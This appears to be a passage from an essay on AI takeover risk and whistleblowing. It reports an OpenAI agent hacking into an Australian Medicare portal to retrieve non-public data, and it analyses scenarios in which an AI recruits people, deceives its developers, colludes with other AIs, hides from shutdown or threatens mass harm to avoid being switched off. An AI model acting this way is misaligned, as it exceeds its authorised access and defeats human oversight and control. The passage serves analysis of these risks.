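In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government's response shows how slowly a warning can travel. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released by the government. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

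| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 15 September | 88 |
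| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days. Its security team found the incident while looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs, and the company took another four weeks to send an email. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that the agents did not access anyone's medical records. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, and said it should have handled its response better.

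The nine days the government took may be more relevant to a recruit. OpenAI wrote to an address for tips from the public, and the email went unread for almost 36 hours. Staff first looked at it on a Friday afternoon and began checking the flaw the following Monday. OpenAI was one of the best-known companies in the world, and it offered to brief staff and supply evidence. An unknown freelancer writing to the same address would have had neither advantage.

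The case may overstate the delay in a real emergency. The email described a "security vulnerability" and said OpenAI had found no sign that the agent still had access. Officials might move much faster if they thought an AI was trying to seize power. The case also involved no secret plot for a recruit to reveal, and nobody seems to have noticed the breach until OpenAI went looking for it.

California requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Medicare breach probably would not have counted as a critical incident, because it doesn't appear to have injured anyone. Even if it had, the deadline would have started only once OpenAI discovered the breach, which took weeks.

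### Reports that come too late

Suppose an AI takes on its 20 witting recruits at a steady pace over six months, after which nobody can stop it. If a report takes three months to lead to action, only the first ten recruits can report in time. With *q* at 5 per cent, and *r* at 20 per cent for those ten and zero for the rest, the chance of an effective report falls from 18 per cent to about 10 per cent.

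People might not know when the deadline had passed. In the quieter scenario that Shulman described to Patel, the developers still see good results after they have lost control. An engineer who then reported something odd would contradict all the company's test results. His colleagues might ask other AI systems to check his story, but in this scenario those systems are all part of the plot too.

Even if they believed him, they might not be able to shut everything down. In a scenario exercise in Washington, the players noticed that an AI had gone rogue and spent a few months unplugging servers around the world. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere, and most of the players agreed afterwards that it would probably have beaten them. But a game shows only what its players find plausible, and an AI that needed thousands of chips could not hide so easily.

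An AI might also survive by making people afraid to attack it. When Pasechnik defected in 1989, he told the British about a huge illegal Soviet weapons programme, and they believed him. But the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, so Britain and the United States could only put diplomatic pressure on its leaders, and the programme continued. Similarly, if an AI could threaten millions of people, its developers might not dare to switch it off, even if they knew exactly what it was and where it ran.

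A late report could still be useful. If the AI was bluffing about its weapons, the people who were supposed to have built them would know. A technician who trusted the authorities to protect him could tell them where he had set up the AI's backup servers.
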